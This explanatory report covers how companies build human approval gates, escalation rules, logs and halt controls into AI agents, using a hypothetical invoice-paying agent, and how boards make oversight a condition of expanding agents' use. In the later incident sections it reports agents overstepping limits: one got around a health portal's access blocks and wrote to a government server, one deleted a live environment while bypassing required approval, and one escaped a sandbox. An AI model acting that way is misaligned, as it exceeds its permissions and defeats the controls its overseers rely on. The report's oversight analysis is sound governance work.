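# Human oversight of AI agents as a condition of board approval for wider deployment

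## AI agents, boards and the decision to expand their use

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and can act through other systems, for example by sending a payment. Many companies that already run a few agents want to give them more work. Before they do, management often has to show the board of directors and the compliance team that people can approve, stop or take over the agents' work. The compliance team checks that the company follows laws, regulators' rules and its own policies. People disagree about how much human control is needed and what kind.

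### From answering to acting

Until about 2025, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, the normal arrangement was that a chatbot produced text and a person decided what to do with it. Agents can now take the next step themselves. TCS, an IT company that sells such systems, gives an example from accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. An employee asks a conversational tool which invoices above $50,000 are awaiting approval, and the tool answers without changing anything. An agent that finds a mismatch between an invoice and a purchase order can look up the contract, work out a correction, and either send it for approval or make the correction itself.

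A hypothetical company receives a few thousand supplier invoices a month and uses an agent to process them. The agent opens each invoice, reads the supplier, amount and bank details, and compares them with the purchase order and delivery record. If everything matches, it adds the invoice to the next payment run. It can also send the money if the company allows it.

Some AI agents already do most of the work of paying invoices. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing and payment software, reported that its payment agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches in five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, published by the trade publication PYMNTS, notes that a human or a separate system must still approve the release before any money moves. On Coupa's figures, the average batch held about 171 payments worth about $1.4 million, so a single approval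 can cover many invoices. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, finds that some enterprises go further and let AI carry out particular accounts-payable tasks from end to end with minimal human intervention.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, meaning the systems it can reach and what it can do in them, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps. The two can vary independently. An invoice agent might have access to the bank account but follow a rigid procedure, while another might reason freely about disputed bills but only be able to read the files.

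The company might expand the invoice agent's use by giving it more cases (such as invoices with no purchase order), more users in other subsidiaries, or another business function such as staff expenses. Or it might keep the workload the same and give the agent more authority, letting it release payments it previously only prepared. This last step deserves the most care, because a payment is hard to reverse. IMDA lists payments, along with permanently deleting data, among the irreversible actions for which companies should consider human approval.

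### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the agent stops and a person must approve before it continues. An invoice agent, for example, prepares a batch of payments and waits for approval. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the agent acts within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. The invoice agent pays ordinary invoices by itself, and someone in finance watches the payments and can halt them.

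An approval gate is a point in the work that the agent cannot pass without a recorded human decision. Instructing the agent to ask before paying does not create a gate if the agent holds working bank credentials, because it may fail to follow the instruction. Escalation means passing a case to a person when a stated condition is met. PYMNTS names some natural conditions for payments, such as new bank details for an existing supplier, an unusually high amount, or a first payment to an unfamiliar recipient.

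Companies often combine human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes. At the second level, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. A company at the third level therefore has a human in the loop for large invoices and, if somebody is watching, a human on the loop for the rest. It is worth checking that somebody is, because IMDA's fourth level requires only that someone can audit the agent's actions afterwards, which is too late to stop a payment.

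Most of these controls are familiar to finance departments. Approval gates come from segregation of duties, under which one person prepares a payment and another releases it, so fraud takes two people and a mistake has to get past both. Escalation by amount comes from limits on how much each employee may approve, which send large invoices to more senior staff. ProcureDesk, a vendor of purchasing software, calls both rules non-negotiable for any agent, along with three-way matching (comparing the invoice, order and delivery) and a complete audit trail. It advises companies with 100 to 1,000 employees to keep a human on payment release and on setting up new suppliers. ProcureDesk sells approval workflows of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

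An AI agent can strain segregation of duties, which depends on two parties having separate powers, because it can acquire powers from several people. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have, which would prevent a clerk's agent from releasing payments if the clerk cannot. It also observes that current access management systems work poorly when one agent acts for several users with different permissions. An invoice agent that serves both the clerk who prepares payments and the controller who releases them could end up able to do both.

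### Who decides on expansion

Suppose the finance director wants the invoice agent to start releasing payments under $10,000 without a second person's approval. Usually, management makes the proposal, and risk and compliance teams review it. The board approves budgets, policies and the level of risk the company accepts, but it seldom votes on a single agent.

The large advisory firms describe a similar arrangement. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) says management should decide when a human must approve, review or override, and directors should check that it has done so. Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, says the board should consider AI errors when it sets the company's risk tolerance, while management should put safeguards in place and decide who is accountable for mistakes. The audit committee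 commonly oversees AI risk. PwC reports that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a dedicated technology committee, up from 15% in 2021.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which applies established risk management to AI developers, argues that only the board oversees senior management's decisions, and that without this oversight executives may chase short-term performance and ignore risks. Internal auditors likewise report to the board's audit committee so that the business they inspect does not control them.

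The company cases that IMDA collected are better evidence of practice than this advice on how boards should work, though the companies supplied the cases themselves. At PwC Singapore, an agent system that drafts internal reports has a "use case owner" who is accountable for its use, a technology risk team that advises on controls, a unit that builds and monitors it, and specialists who approve each draft. The drugmaker MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest-level agents go through a light procedure, mid-level agents go through an impact assessment, and the highest-level agents go to a technical architecture review where appropriate. Neither account describes a role for the board in approving individual agents.

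Surveys provide similar but less direct evidence. In *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, Gerut (2026) reports a poll of 108 executives and board members by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, in which 90% of the board members said that responsibility for leading AI effectively belongs with the top executives. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 leaders, found that most chief executives and directors agreed that AI strategy belongs with the executive team. But leading AI is different from approving an agent, and BCG's published results do not cover approval.

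How often boards discuss AI is perhaps better evidence. About a quarter of boards had AI on the agenda at every meeting, according to a survey by the consultancy Protiviti and the directors' network BoardProspects, announced in *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, the American association of corporate directors, just over 62% of directors said their full board sets aside any agenda time for AI. IMDA describes one blockchain company that runs 26 agents across almost all its functions. Boards that spend so little time on AI could not approve each agent individually.

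Boards mostly see aggregate figures. The measures PwC suggests for board reports include the percentage of AI uses at each risk level, the percentage of high-risk systems that pass testing and the number of significant incidents. An agent that handles invoices would be counted within a percentage. The report might discuss it separately once it can send money, because PwC also wants boards to get extra reporting on the riskiest uses and counts autonomous action among the criteria for risk.

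Pressure to let the agent make payments may come from the board rather than from management. In BCG's survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, 61% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. Management also often has not settled who makes the decision. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, based on the research firm's 2026 survey, found that only 4% of respondents named the chief AI officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments.

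### Three meanings of "condition of approval"

When someone says that human oversight is a condition of board approval, the phrase can describe three quite different situations.

The strictest form of board approval is a formal resolution. For example, the directors vote that an invoice agent may release payments if a named control is in place, and the minutes record the decision. The closest systematic evidence on such powers covers AI developers' decisions about their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level risk oversight at three. Naver's policy gives final decisions to the board or its risk committee, and OpenAI's lets the board reverse a decision by management. Anthropic's directors approve the safety policy and receive reports under it. Nine of the 12 developers scored 10% or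 less on this criterion, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion. Since few AI developers reserve these decisions for the board, formal votes on an invoice agent are probably even less common at ordinary manufacturers.

More often the condition is a compliance requirement set under board policy. The directors approve a general rule, for instance that no automated system may commit the company's money without adequate control, and the compliance team turns it into a test that projects pass or fail. MSD's procedure is a technical example. IMDA reports that the company is building a software layer that enforces its policies while agents run, and will have it in place before it enables the higher levels of autonomy. To apply such a requirement, a company must know which agents it covers. Bernhardt (2026) argues in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents* that many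 organisations have no framework for distinguishing the degrees of autonomy their systems already have.

Human oversight can also be an informal expectation that nobody votes on or writes down. The Corporate Governance Institute's *The board's role in AI governance* tells directors that they need not learn every agent's technical details but should constantly ask where the human oversight is. A finance director who expects that question will put a human sign-off into the proposal before anyone demands one. The expectation may be especially influential because directors feel unsure about AI and can ask who signs something off without knowing how the software works. In the survey in INSEAD Knowledge's *Adult Supervision*, which covered directors from 83 mainly large European and US firms, most respondents cited their own AI literacy as a barrier to overseeing AI.

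The practical difference is who can lift the condition. If the board set it by resolution, only the board can waive it. A compliance team that wrote the condition into a standard can usually grant an exception, and will leave a record when it does. An informal expectation can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, perhaps because a new chair asks about something else.

### What is in dispute

People hold three competing views of what the condition should be. The first is that a person should approve any consequential action before the agent takes it, so the invoice agent would keep preparing payments and someone else would keep releasing them. The second is that limits and monitoring should replace routine approval. The agent would pay known suppliers at known bank accounts up to a cap, and people would handle the exceptions. The third is that the agent's authority should widen in stages.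 A person would release every payment at first, and the agent could then pay small invoices, and later larger ones, as its record justified it.

Many writers combine parts of more than one position. Sharma (2026), in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, wants defined pause points where a human must authorise high-stakes actions, but also tells boards to stop auditing how agents carry out their work and govern the objectives they pursue instead. IMDA recommends combining approval checkpoints, automated monitoring and a gradual roll-out, and concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

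The choice among the three options depends on four questions. Do human reviewers catch the agent's errors, or do they approve its work with little checking because earlier batches were fine? How much of the time the agent saves goes to review? Does a human signature satisfy directors' legal duties and regulators' demands? Are companies with such oversight more willing to give their agents more to do?

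## How human approval and escalation are built into an agent's work

To pay a supplier $12,400, for example, an AI model must produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular inputs. Other software then carries out the request. A company can put its approval gate in that software, where it still works if the model misreads an invoice or ignores its instructions.

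### From proposed action to recorded decision

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether company agents are ready for use, describes a hypothetical payment that goes through an approval gate. Someone asks a finance agent to pay a registered supplier $75,000 using saved bank details. The requester is allowed to create payment requests, but company policy requires a finance approver for payments above $50,000, and nobody has approved this one. The agent's memory shows an earlier payment to the same supplier, which could make the request look routine.

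The agent prepares the tool call, and a rule outside the model checks it. In LangChain's toolkit for building agents, described in the manual *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer lists the tools that need approval and can add a condition on the inputs, so that payments above $50,000 stop for approval and smaller ones go through. Because the rule is ordinary code, persuasive text in an invoice cannot change how it is applied. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models, describes rules at several levels, including cost ceilings and data rules that an organisation sets and no single project can override.

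If the rule matches, the software saves the agent's state and suspends the run. The $75,000 payment has been prepared but not sent. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), the last chance to block a tool call cleanly is when it crosses the system's boundary. After that, the company can only try to undo the action.

When a run stops for approval, LangChain's software shows the reviewer the tool's name and its inputs, which for a payment may be little more than a payee and an amount. To check the payment properly, the reviewer also needs the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record, the bank details on file and the rule that stopped the run. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. In a report on managing agent risks, written after an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues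 (2026) cite research by the AI developer Anthropic which found that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They also cite a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers could give reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

The reviewer can approve the call, edit its inputs or reject it with a reason, and the software records the decision. Sure calls for a receipt that holds the requester's identity and role, the policy version, the threshold, the time and a hash of the request. The hash is a short digital fingerprint that ties the approval to one exact payment, so it no longer matches if the agent later changes the amount.

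If the reviewer rejects a call, the software skips it and gives the model the reviewer's reason when the run resumes. The model may then try something else. If the reviewer edits the call, the edited version runs, but LangChain warns that a large edit can lead the model to run the tool more than once. An accounts payable agent could then pay the same invoice twice.

The rule also runs again when the agent resumes. If it no longer requires approval, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, a rule might hold payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. If a payment is held on day 29 and the controller rejects it on day 31, the money still goes out because the rule no longer applies. A developer can prevent this by basing the rule only on facts that stay fixed while the run waits.

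### Before the action, after it, or only on a trigger

Requiring approval before the agent acts is the only arrangement in which a person sees every payment while it can still be stopped without cost. It also takes the most reviewing time, and reviewers can become less attentive after a long run of harmless requests.

In after-the-fact review, the agent acts first and a person inspects the result. This suits work that the company can correct. If the agent books an invoice to the wrong department, an accountant can move it at the end of the month, but if it pays a fraudster, the accountant finds out only after the money has gone. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which lets them check its work without delaying each step.

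In trigger-based escalation, the agent works alone until a rule detects a risk. Reviewers see far fewer cases, but nobody sees the cases the rule lets through, so the protection depends on how well the rule detects risks.

Existing products mix these arrangements. OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request confirmation or hand control to a person who changes the inputs.

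A gate can also do more than allow or block an action. Tallam describes rules that reduce an agent's permissions partway through a task, rewrite the proposed action, or hold it until a condition is met. If one supplier looked suspicious, the company could remove the invoice agent's access to payments and let it keep matching invoices while somebody investigated.

### What sets off an escalation

A dollar threshold is the easiest trigger to write, but it misses small frauds. In *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, an article for the automation company Zapier, Gillespie (2026) imagines an agent that sends $5,000 to a fraudster because the letterhead looked official. Someone can also stay under the threshold by splitting a large bill into ten invoices of $9,000 each. A running total for each supplier would catch the split, but Tallam points out that conventional permission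 software checks each request separately, so the company has to build the running total itself.

Whether an action can be reversed is a better guide to the harm it could do. Tallam proposes that companies classify each kind of action in advance as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and require explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. But a reversible action can become irreversible later. For example, staff can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but this does not recover money that a payment run has already sent to the new account.

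A trigger for sensitive data depends on someone having labelled the data. It may also be too broad in accounts payable, where nearly every invoice contains bank details and a literal rule would stop them all. Sometimes the risk comes from a combination of steps. An agent might have permission to read a confidential contract and permission to email suppliers, but a company would not want it to email them what it read in the contract, so the rule has to track what the agent has already read.

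A model's own statement of its confidence is an unreliable basis for deciding when an agent should ask for help. The statement is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that the model is right 95 times out of 100 when it answers "95%". A good forgery is especially dangerous because everything on the page supports a confident answer, so the agent may not ask for help.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply methods from control engineering to agents in *The CASE Framework*. They argue that no single signal of an agent's performance is clean, and they would combine several and widen human review when the combined estimate is uncertain. For an invoice, the signals might include whether a second program reads the same amount from the scan and how far the bill differs from the supplier's usual ones. The company can test the combined score on old invoices whose correct treatment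 it knows. If invoices scored at 95% have errors as often as those scored at 70%, the score is useless as a trigger for human review.

A conflict with company policy can also stop the agent, but only if software can apply the policy. Software can apply a payment limit, for example, but not a rule that expenses must be "reasonable". The policy also has to be current. In another of Sure's invented cases, an agent that answers questions about leave finds an outdated policy page. A check against the same page would find no conflict in an answer based on it.

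### Permissions, logs and a way to stop

Narrow permissions limit the damage when a trigger misses something. Bengio and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. Tallam's design gives an agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation shares, so the clerk would not gain the controller's powers by using an agent they share. A test version of the rule engine applied this limit correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

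Logs let the company reconstruct what happened. They should record what the agent received, which tools it called with which inputs, what the tools returned and who approved each action. The agent should not be able to edit the logs. Bengio and colleagues add that logs need their own protection because they can contain sensitive data, which here includes suppliers' bank details.

Rollback means returning systems to an earlier state. The usual method pairs each action with another that cancels it, such as a reversing entry in the accounts. Some actions cannot be reliably cancelled this way. Nobody can unsend an email, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment.

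The control that halts the agent has to run separately, so that the agent cannot disable it. It can work in stages. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe, starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive systems, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. For an invoice agent, cutting off access to the bank will often be enough, but this will not recall payments the bank has already received. The halt procedure should therefore also specify who phones the bank.

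Somebody has to be responsible for using these controls. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox*, an opinion article for directors, recommends that every agent have a named owner, who answers for its purpose and limits, and its own credentials. If five agents share one bank login, the company cannot easily tell which of them made a payment or shut out one without stopping the rest.

The company also needs a rule for when no reviewer answers. According to LangChain, a suspended run can wait for minutes, hours or days, so an invoice could sit unnoticed past its due date. A time limit can be worse if the run resumes when it expires. In Tallam's scheme, a "pause" can work this way, while an "escalation" waits for an answer. If a company used a timed pause for payments, the agent could pay an invoice without approval while the controller is on holiday.

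Sure proposes that the system "fail closed", holding or escalating the action when approval is missing. That is the right default for payments, although suppliers will complain about late payments. The company can reduce the delay by naming a deputy and setting the reviewer's deadline a few days before the invoice is due. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend that the most severe alerts go straight to the accountable executive.

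### A table of permissions for the invoice agent

The table below shows the rules that the hypothetical company from the previous section might set if it accepted the finance director's proposal to let the agent release payments under $10,000. The amounts are only examples.

| Action | Approval | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and compare them with orders and deliveries | Runs alone | The agent changes nothing |
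| Add a matching invoice to the next payment run | Runs alone | Staff can remove it before release |
| Pay a matching invoice under $10,000 from a known supplier | Runs alone | Bank details unchanged; daily caps per supplier and overall |
| Pay a matching invoice of $10,000 to $50,000 | One person | The controller approves |
| Pay an invoice of up to $50,000 with no matching order | One person | The manager who bought the goods confirms the purchase |
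| Pay any invoice above $50,000 | Two people | The controller and the finance director approve |
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details | Two people | One of them phones the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice |
| Pay an account that is not in the supplier records | Forbidden | The payment system refuses it |
| Raise its own limits, edit the log or approve its own request | Forbidden | The agent has no credentials for these actions |

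The third row is the contentious one. ProcureDesk's advice, described earlier, would keep a person involved in every payment release. Corporate Board Member insists on human approval for payments and other high-risk actions that could be irreversible and have a material effect, which leaves open whether a $9,000 payment is material.

Requiring two approvals takes more work to build than requiring one. LangChain's software accepts a single decision for each paused tool call, so the company would have to add a second approval step, perhaps in the bank's own payment system. The software must also check that the two approvers are different people.

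### Where companies draw the line

Companies differ widely in how much they let AI do without approval. The research firm Centiment surveyed 518 US executives for Zapier from 1 to 7 July 2026. Gillespie reports that 30% said their companies give AI autonomy on most tasks and intervene only for high-stakes actions. Another 29% said people approve most AI-powered actions, and 26% said people approve every action that is feasible to review manually. The other 15% said their AI-powered tasks run without any human approval.

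These groups are less distinct than they look. A company that processes thousands of invoices and approves everything "feasible" might review a smaller share of actions than a company that approves "most" of them. In addition, the questions were about AI-powered work in general, which includes simpler tools than agents.

All the respondents were directors (senior managers, not board members), vice-presidents or above, at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. The results therefore do not cover companies without a written policy, where oversight may well be weaker.

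In the survey, 66% of companies based their rules for what needs approval on regulation or compliance, 52% on whether they could undo the action, and 49% on its monetary value or business impact. The rules varied by department at 62% of the companies. Among executives, 79% would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000.

Gillespie's article promotes a feature Zapier sells that pauses automated work for human approval. Gillespie also claims that companies requiring approval for every action where feasible get no better output than those that intervene only in high-stakes work, but gives no figures on output quality to support this.

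### What the board receives

Directors need a short report on whether the controls exist and work, because they will not read the agent's logs. Each item in the report has limits.

Corporate Board Member advises directors to ask for a register that lists every agent with its owner, its risk tier and what it can do. The register proves that the company has identified the listed agents and made somebody responsible for each, but not that the list is complete or that the owners carry out their responsibilities. Internal auditors can test completeness by comparing the register with the credentials that the IT department has issued.

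Escalation counts show the board that the agent sends some cases to people, but not whether it misses others it should send. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 invoices in a month and sends 240 to reviewers, who reject six. The board still does not know how many of the other 2,760 should have been escalated. If the number escalated falls to 100 the next month, the agent may have improved, or somebody may have raised the threshold for escalation.

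The six rejections are overrides, and they show that reviewers can and sometimes do overrule the agent. But an override rate of 2.5% could mean either that the agent is usually right or that reviewers rarely check its work. IMDA recommends monitoring response times as well as override rates, since a typical approval time of four seconds, for example, would show that reviewers were not reading the invoices.

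Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the manual for another agent toolkit, describes a "trust" option that lets one reply approve the current tool call and later calls to the same tool for the rest of the session. One recorded approval could cover 40 payments, so a board report should give the number of payments that a person examined individually.

Incident counts include only the errors that somebody found. In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives said their company had suffered negative consequences from using AI without human review. Of the executives whose companies had experienced AI-related problems, 49% said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% at companies without such problems. One explanation Gillespie suggests is that companies that watch AI closely notice more of its mistakes. A rise in incidents after a company improves its monitoring may therefore be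 a good sign, and a report of no incidents may mean that nobody looked for them. It helps to say who found each error, because an error that a supplier reported had already got past the company's controls.

Staff who test the halt function should record the date, how long the agent took to stop and how many payments went out before it stopped. Telukunta and colleagues recommend drills in which staff deliberately shut agents down or feed them false information through their tools. A successful drill proves that the control worked on that version of the agent under those conditions, but staff might still fail to notice a problem at the weekend and use the control. The company should repeat the test after any major change to the agent.

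The approval gate needs its own test. Sure argues that logs can prove what happened without proving that the controls would have stopped an invalid action. The company could submit the $75,000 payment to a test system without approval, check that the system holds it, then add the approval and submit it again. Directors can understand the result without knowing how the software works. It is also more direct evidence that the gate works than a year of approval records in which nobody tried to get around it.

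## The case for requiring human sign-off before expansion

People who favour human sign-off would reject the finance director's proposal to let the invoice agent pay bills under $10,000 by itself. They generally want a person to approve only consequential actions, such as sending money.

### The arguments for sign-off

The simplest argument for sign-off is that some actions cannot be undone. A controller can correct a wrong bank account in minutes before a payment goes out, but an alert from a monitoring system may arrive too late. Corporate Board Member applies the same reasoning to deleting data and to intellectual property, and opposes any unsupervised AI decisions in areas that are highly regulated or affect safety. Computer Weekly's *Moving agentic AI from innovation theatre to enterprise production* reports that an agent at Malaysia's Ryt Bank sets up the transaction a customer asks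 for but moves no money until a human confirms it.

This argument is weaker when the possible loss is small. A large company might reasonably prefer losing $9,000 occasionally to paying people to check thousands of invoices. Supporters of sign-off can reply that an agent may repeat one mistake across dozens of payments in an afternoon, but a daily cap would limit that loss. The argument is strongest where a single action, such as deleting a database, could do serious damage and no cap would help.

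A second argument is that someone with authority has to answer for each important decision. A company cannot discipline an agent, and a regulator cannot usefully question one. *What does agentic AI mean for boards?* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion held by Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards. Eddie Lamb, global head of cyber at the insurer Hiscox, asked how a company could reconstruct the audit trail after retiring a model that had made tens of thousands of decisions. If a person approved each important decision, an investigator can at least ask that person what they saw and why they agreed.

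Large financial firms use similar language. In a blog post from the software vendor SAS, Andrea Pohlman of the insurer Allianz says "human in the lead" has replaced "human in the loop". According to the post, AI speeds up Allianz's high-volume claims while people remain responsible for the final decision.

But being responsible for an agent is different from approving its actions. A finance director can answer for an agent that pays 3,000 invoices unattended, just as she answers for staff she does not watch. Accountability therefore requires a named owner, but requires sign-off only if people cannot fairly answer for decisions they never saw. Patel quotes Jonathan Knight, Board Intelligence's chief product officer, who wants both: "We believe in human review and clear accountability at every stage."

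The third argument is that directors who are unsure about AI still have long experience of judging people and procedures. They can ask whether the person who checked the payments was qualified, how many they rejected and whether they had any reason to overlook problems. Directors already ask whether a competent auditor examined the company's accounts, and they do not recalculate the figures themselves.

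Reviewers are only partly comparable to auditors, who are trained and independent and follow a method for choosing what to test. A reviewer approving an agent's payment may see only the payee and the amount. If reviewers miss many of the agent's errors, their approval would give directors poor evidence that the payments were correct.

### Who has required human approval

Companies seldom publish their board minutes, and public cases that name a board's decision are hard to find. No public record shows that a board or risk committee made the decision in any of the cases below. Some published examples are hypothetical, such as one in a legal article on Mondaq, in which a board orders central approval of AI projects after a customer complains and no executive can say who approved the chatbot. The real cases involve senior managers, or companies that have not said who decided.

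Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is the clearest case because the company itself confirms the requirement. In December 2025, an outage affected a tool that customers use to track their AWS spending. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. It did not say who decided this. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Amazon also did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents. If colleagues review only the access, an agent could still make many changes after one approval.

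The better-known case is in Amazon's retail business, and Amazon disputes it. In early March 2026, the retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's technology, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that, according to his briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from someone more senior for any AI-assisted changes.

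Amazon publicly called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *'Proceed with caution'*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), includes both the newspaper's account and Amazon's statement that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this sign-off.

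Leaked documents suggest that Amazon tightened its procedures in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. An early version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but the Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that this reference was removed before the meeting.

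Both accounts could be accurate if Amazon added checks for every change to its most important systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, but the report of a sign-off rule remains disputed. Amazon's response and the two Fortune articles came out the week of the meeting, too early to tell whether the extra checks reduced outages.

The US State Department, which has senior officials rather than a board, was still exploring how to use agents when Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, discussed its plans in April 2026. FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reports that the department may use agents to help organise moves for the thousands of diplomats who change posts every two or three years, but wants guardrails in place first. Employees will be accountable for the outcomes of what agents do, and agents will not make foreign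 policy decisions. Ritualo also wants to monitor which decisions an agent makes and why. These conditions for launching agents do not require a person to approve each action.

Adolfo Lopez of JPMorgan Chase described many current uses of agents as "assistant or delegative", meaning they help employees rather than act independently. According to SAS, he also said the technology is ready and regulations are the constraint. This suggests that some banks keep people in control because of the law, and might give agents more authority if the rules changed.

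None of these cases clearly shows management giving an agent more work on condition that people approve its actions. Amazon confirmed one requirement and denied another, both after outages, and the State Department had not yet launched the agents it was discussing.

### Would an approval gate have stopped the incidents?

The AWS outage seems to support sign-off most directly. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press reports, says that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on and that the outage that followed lasted 13 hours. Amazon describes the interruption as brief and extremely limited, and says the same access problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work.

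Human sign-off before the deletion would probably have helped, because a second engineer could have asked why the agent wanted to delete a working system. But according to Briefly, Kiro already needed approval from two people for its changes. It could act without that approval because it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, quotes a senior Amazon employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". A company that requires sign-off must therefore also remove any permission that lets the agent act without it.

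The retail incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool supports the case for sign-off less well. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so a person already stood between the AI and the live system. A senior engineer's approval would have prevented the mistake only if that engineer had known the wiki was out of date or had tested the change independently. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March outages as a lesson about how companies govern AI, but the outages are weak evidence for requiring another approval.

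The most prominent of the three incidents involved the Australian Medicare portal. On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, an agent researching public spending on medicine approached a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent's access to certain information and that the agent got around the blocks. The agent opened public and non-public files and, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), also wrote files to an internal server.

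OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor but the incident very serious. OpenAI learnt of the access in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian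 inquiry* reports.

Approval at the start of the task would not have prevented this. Marles described the assignment as "a benign task", and almost any reviewer would have let an agent look up health statistics. Requiring approval for every web page would have overwhelmed reviewers with harmless requests. A narrower check might have worked. Software outside the model could have stopped the agent when a site refused it access, or before it wrote to somebody else's server, and asked a person what to do. That check would also have needed to be harder to bypass than the portal's own blocks.

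OpenAI chose a different remedy. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That was much faster than the response to the Medicare breach, but the alarm did not prevent the second hack. Supporters of sign-off can fairly cite this as evidence that monitoring alone may come too late. In response to the Medicare incident, Marles called more broadly for guardrails, which need not include human approval.

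Corporate Board Member cites another incident, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models "broke out" of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. An approval gate controls only the routes its designers know about. An agent that finds another way out will bypass the gate, so a company needs secure isolation as well as sign-off.

### Who takes the blame

Critics object that sign-off can protect senior people at the expense of junior ones. Suppose a clerk approves a batch of 171 payments and one goes to a fraudster. The record shows the clerk's name, but not that the finance director chose the batch size, allowed ten minutes for the check and told everyone that late payments were unacceptable.

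Amazon's public statements show how a company can attribute an outage involving AI to a person. It called the AWS outage "user error" and, according to Gizmodo, said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. This may be correct, since the engineer did have too much access. But somebody else may have set that access up, and the engineer's signature would not have made the engineer responsible for the access. In its response on the retail outages, Amazon did accept some responsibility for the design of its systems, which it said had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

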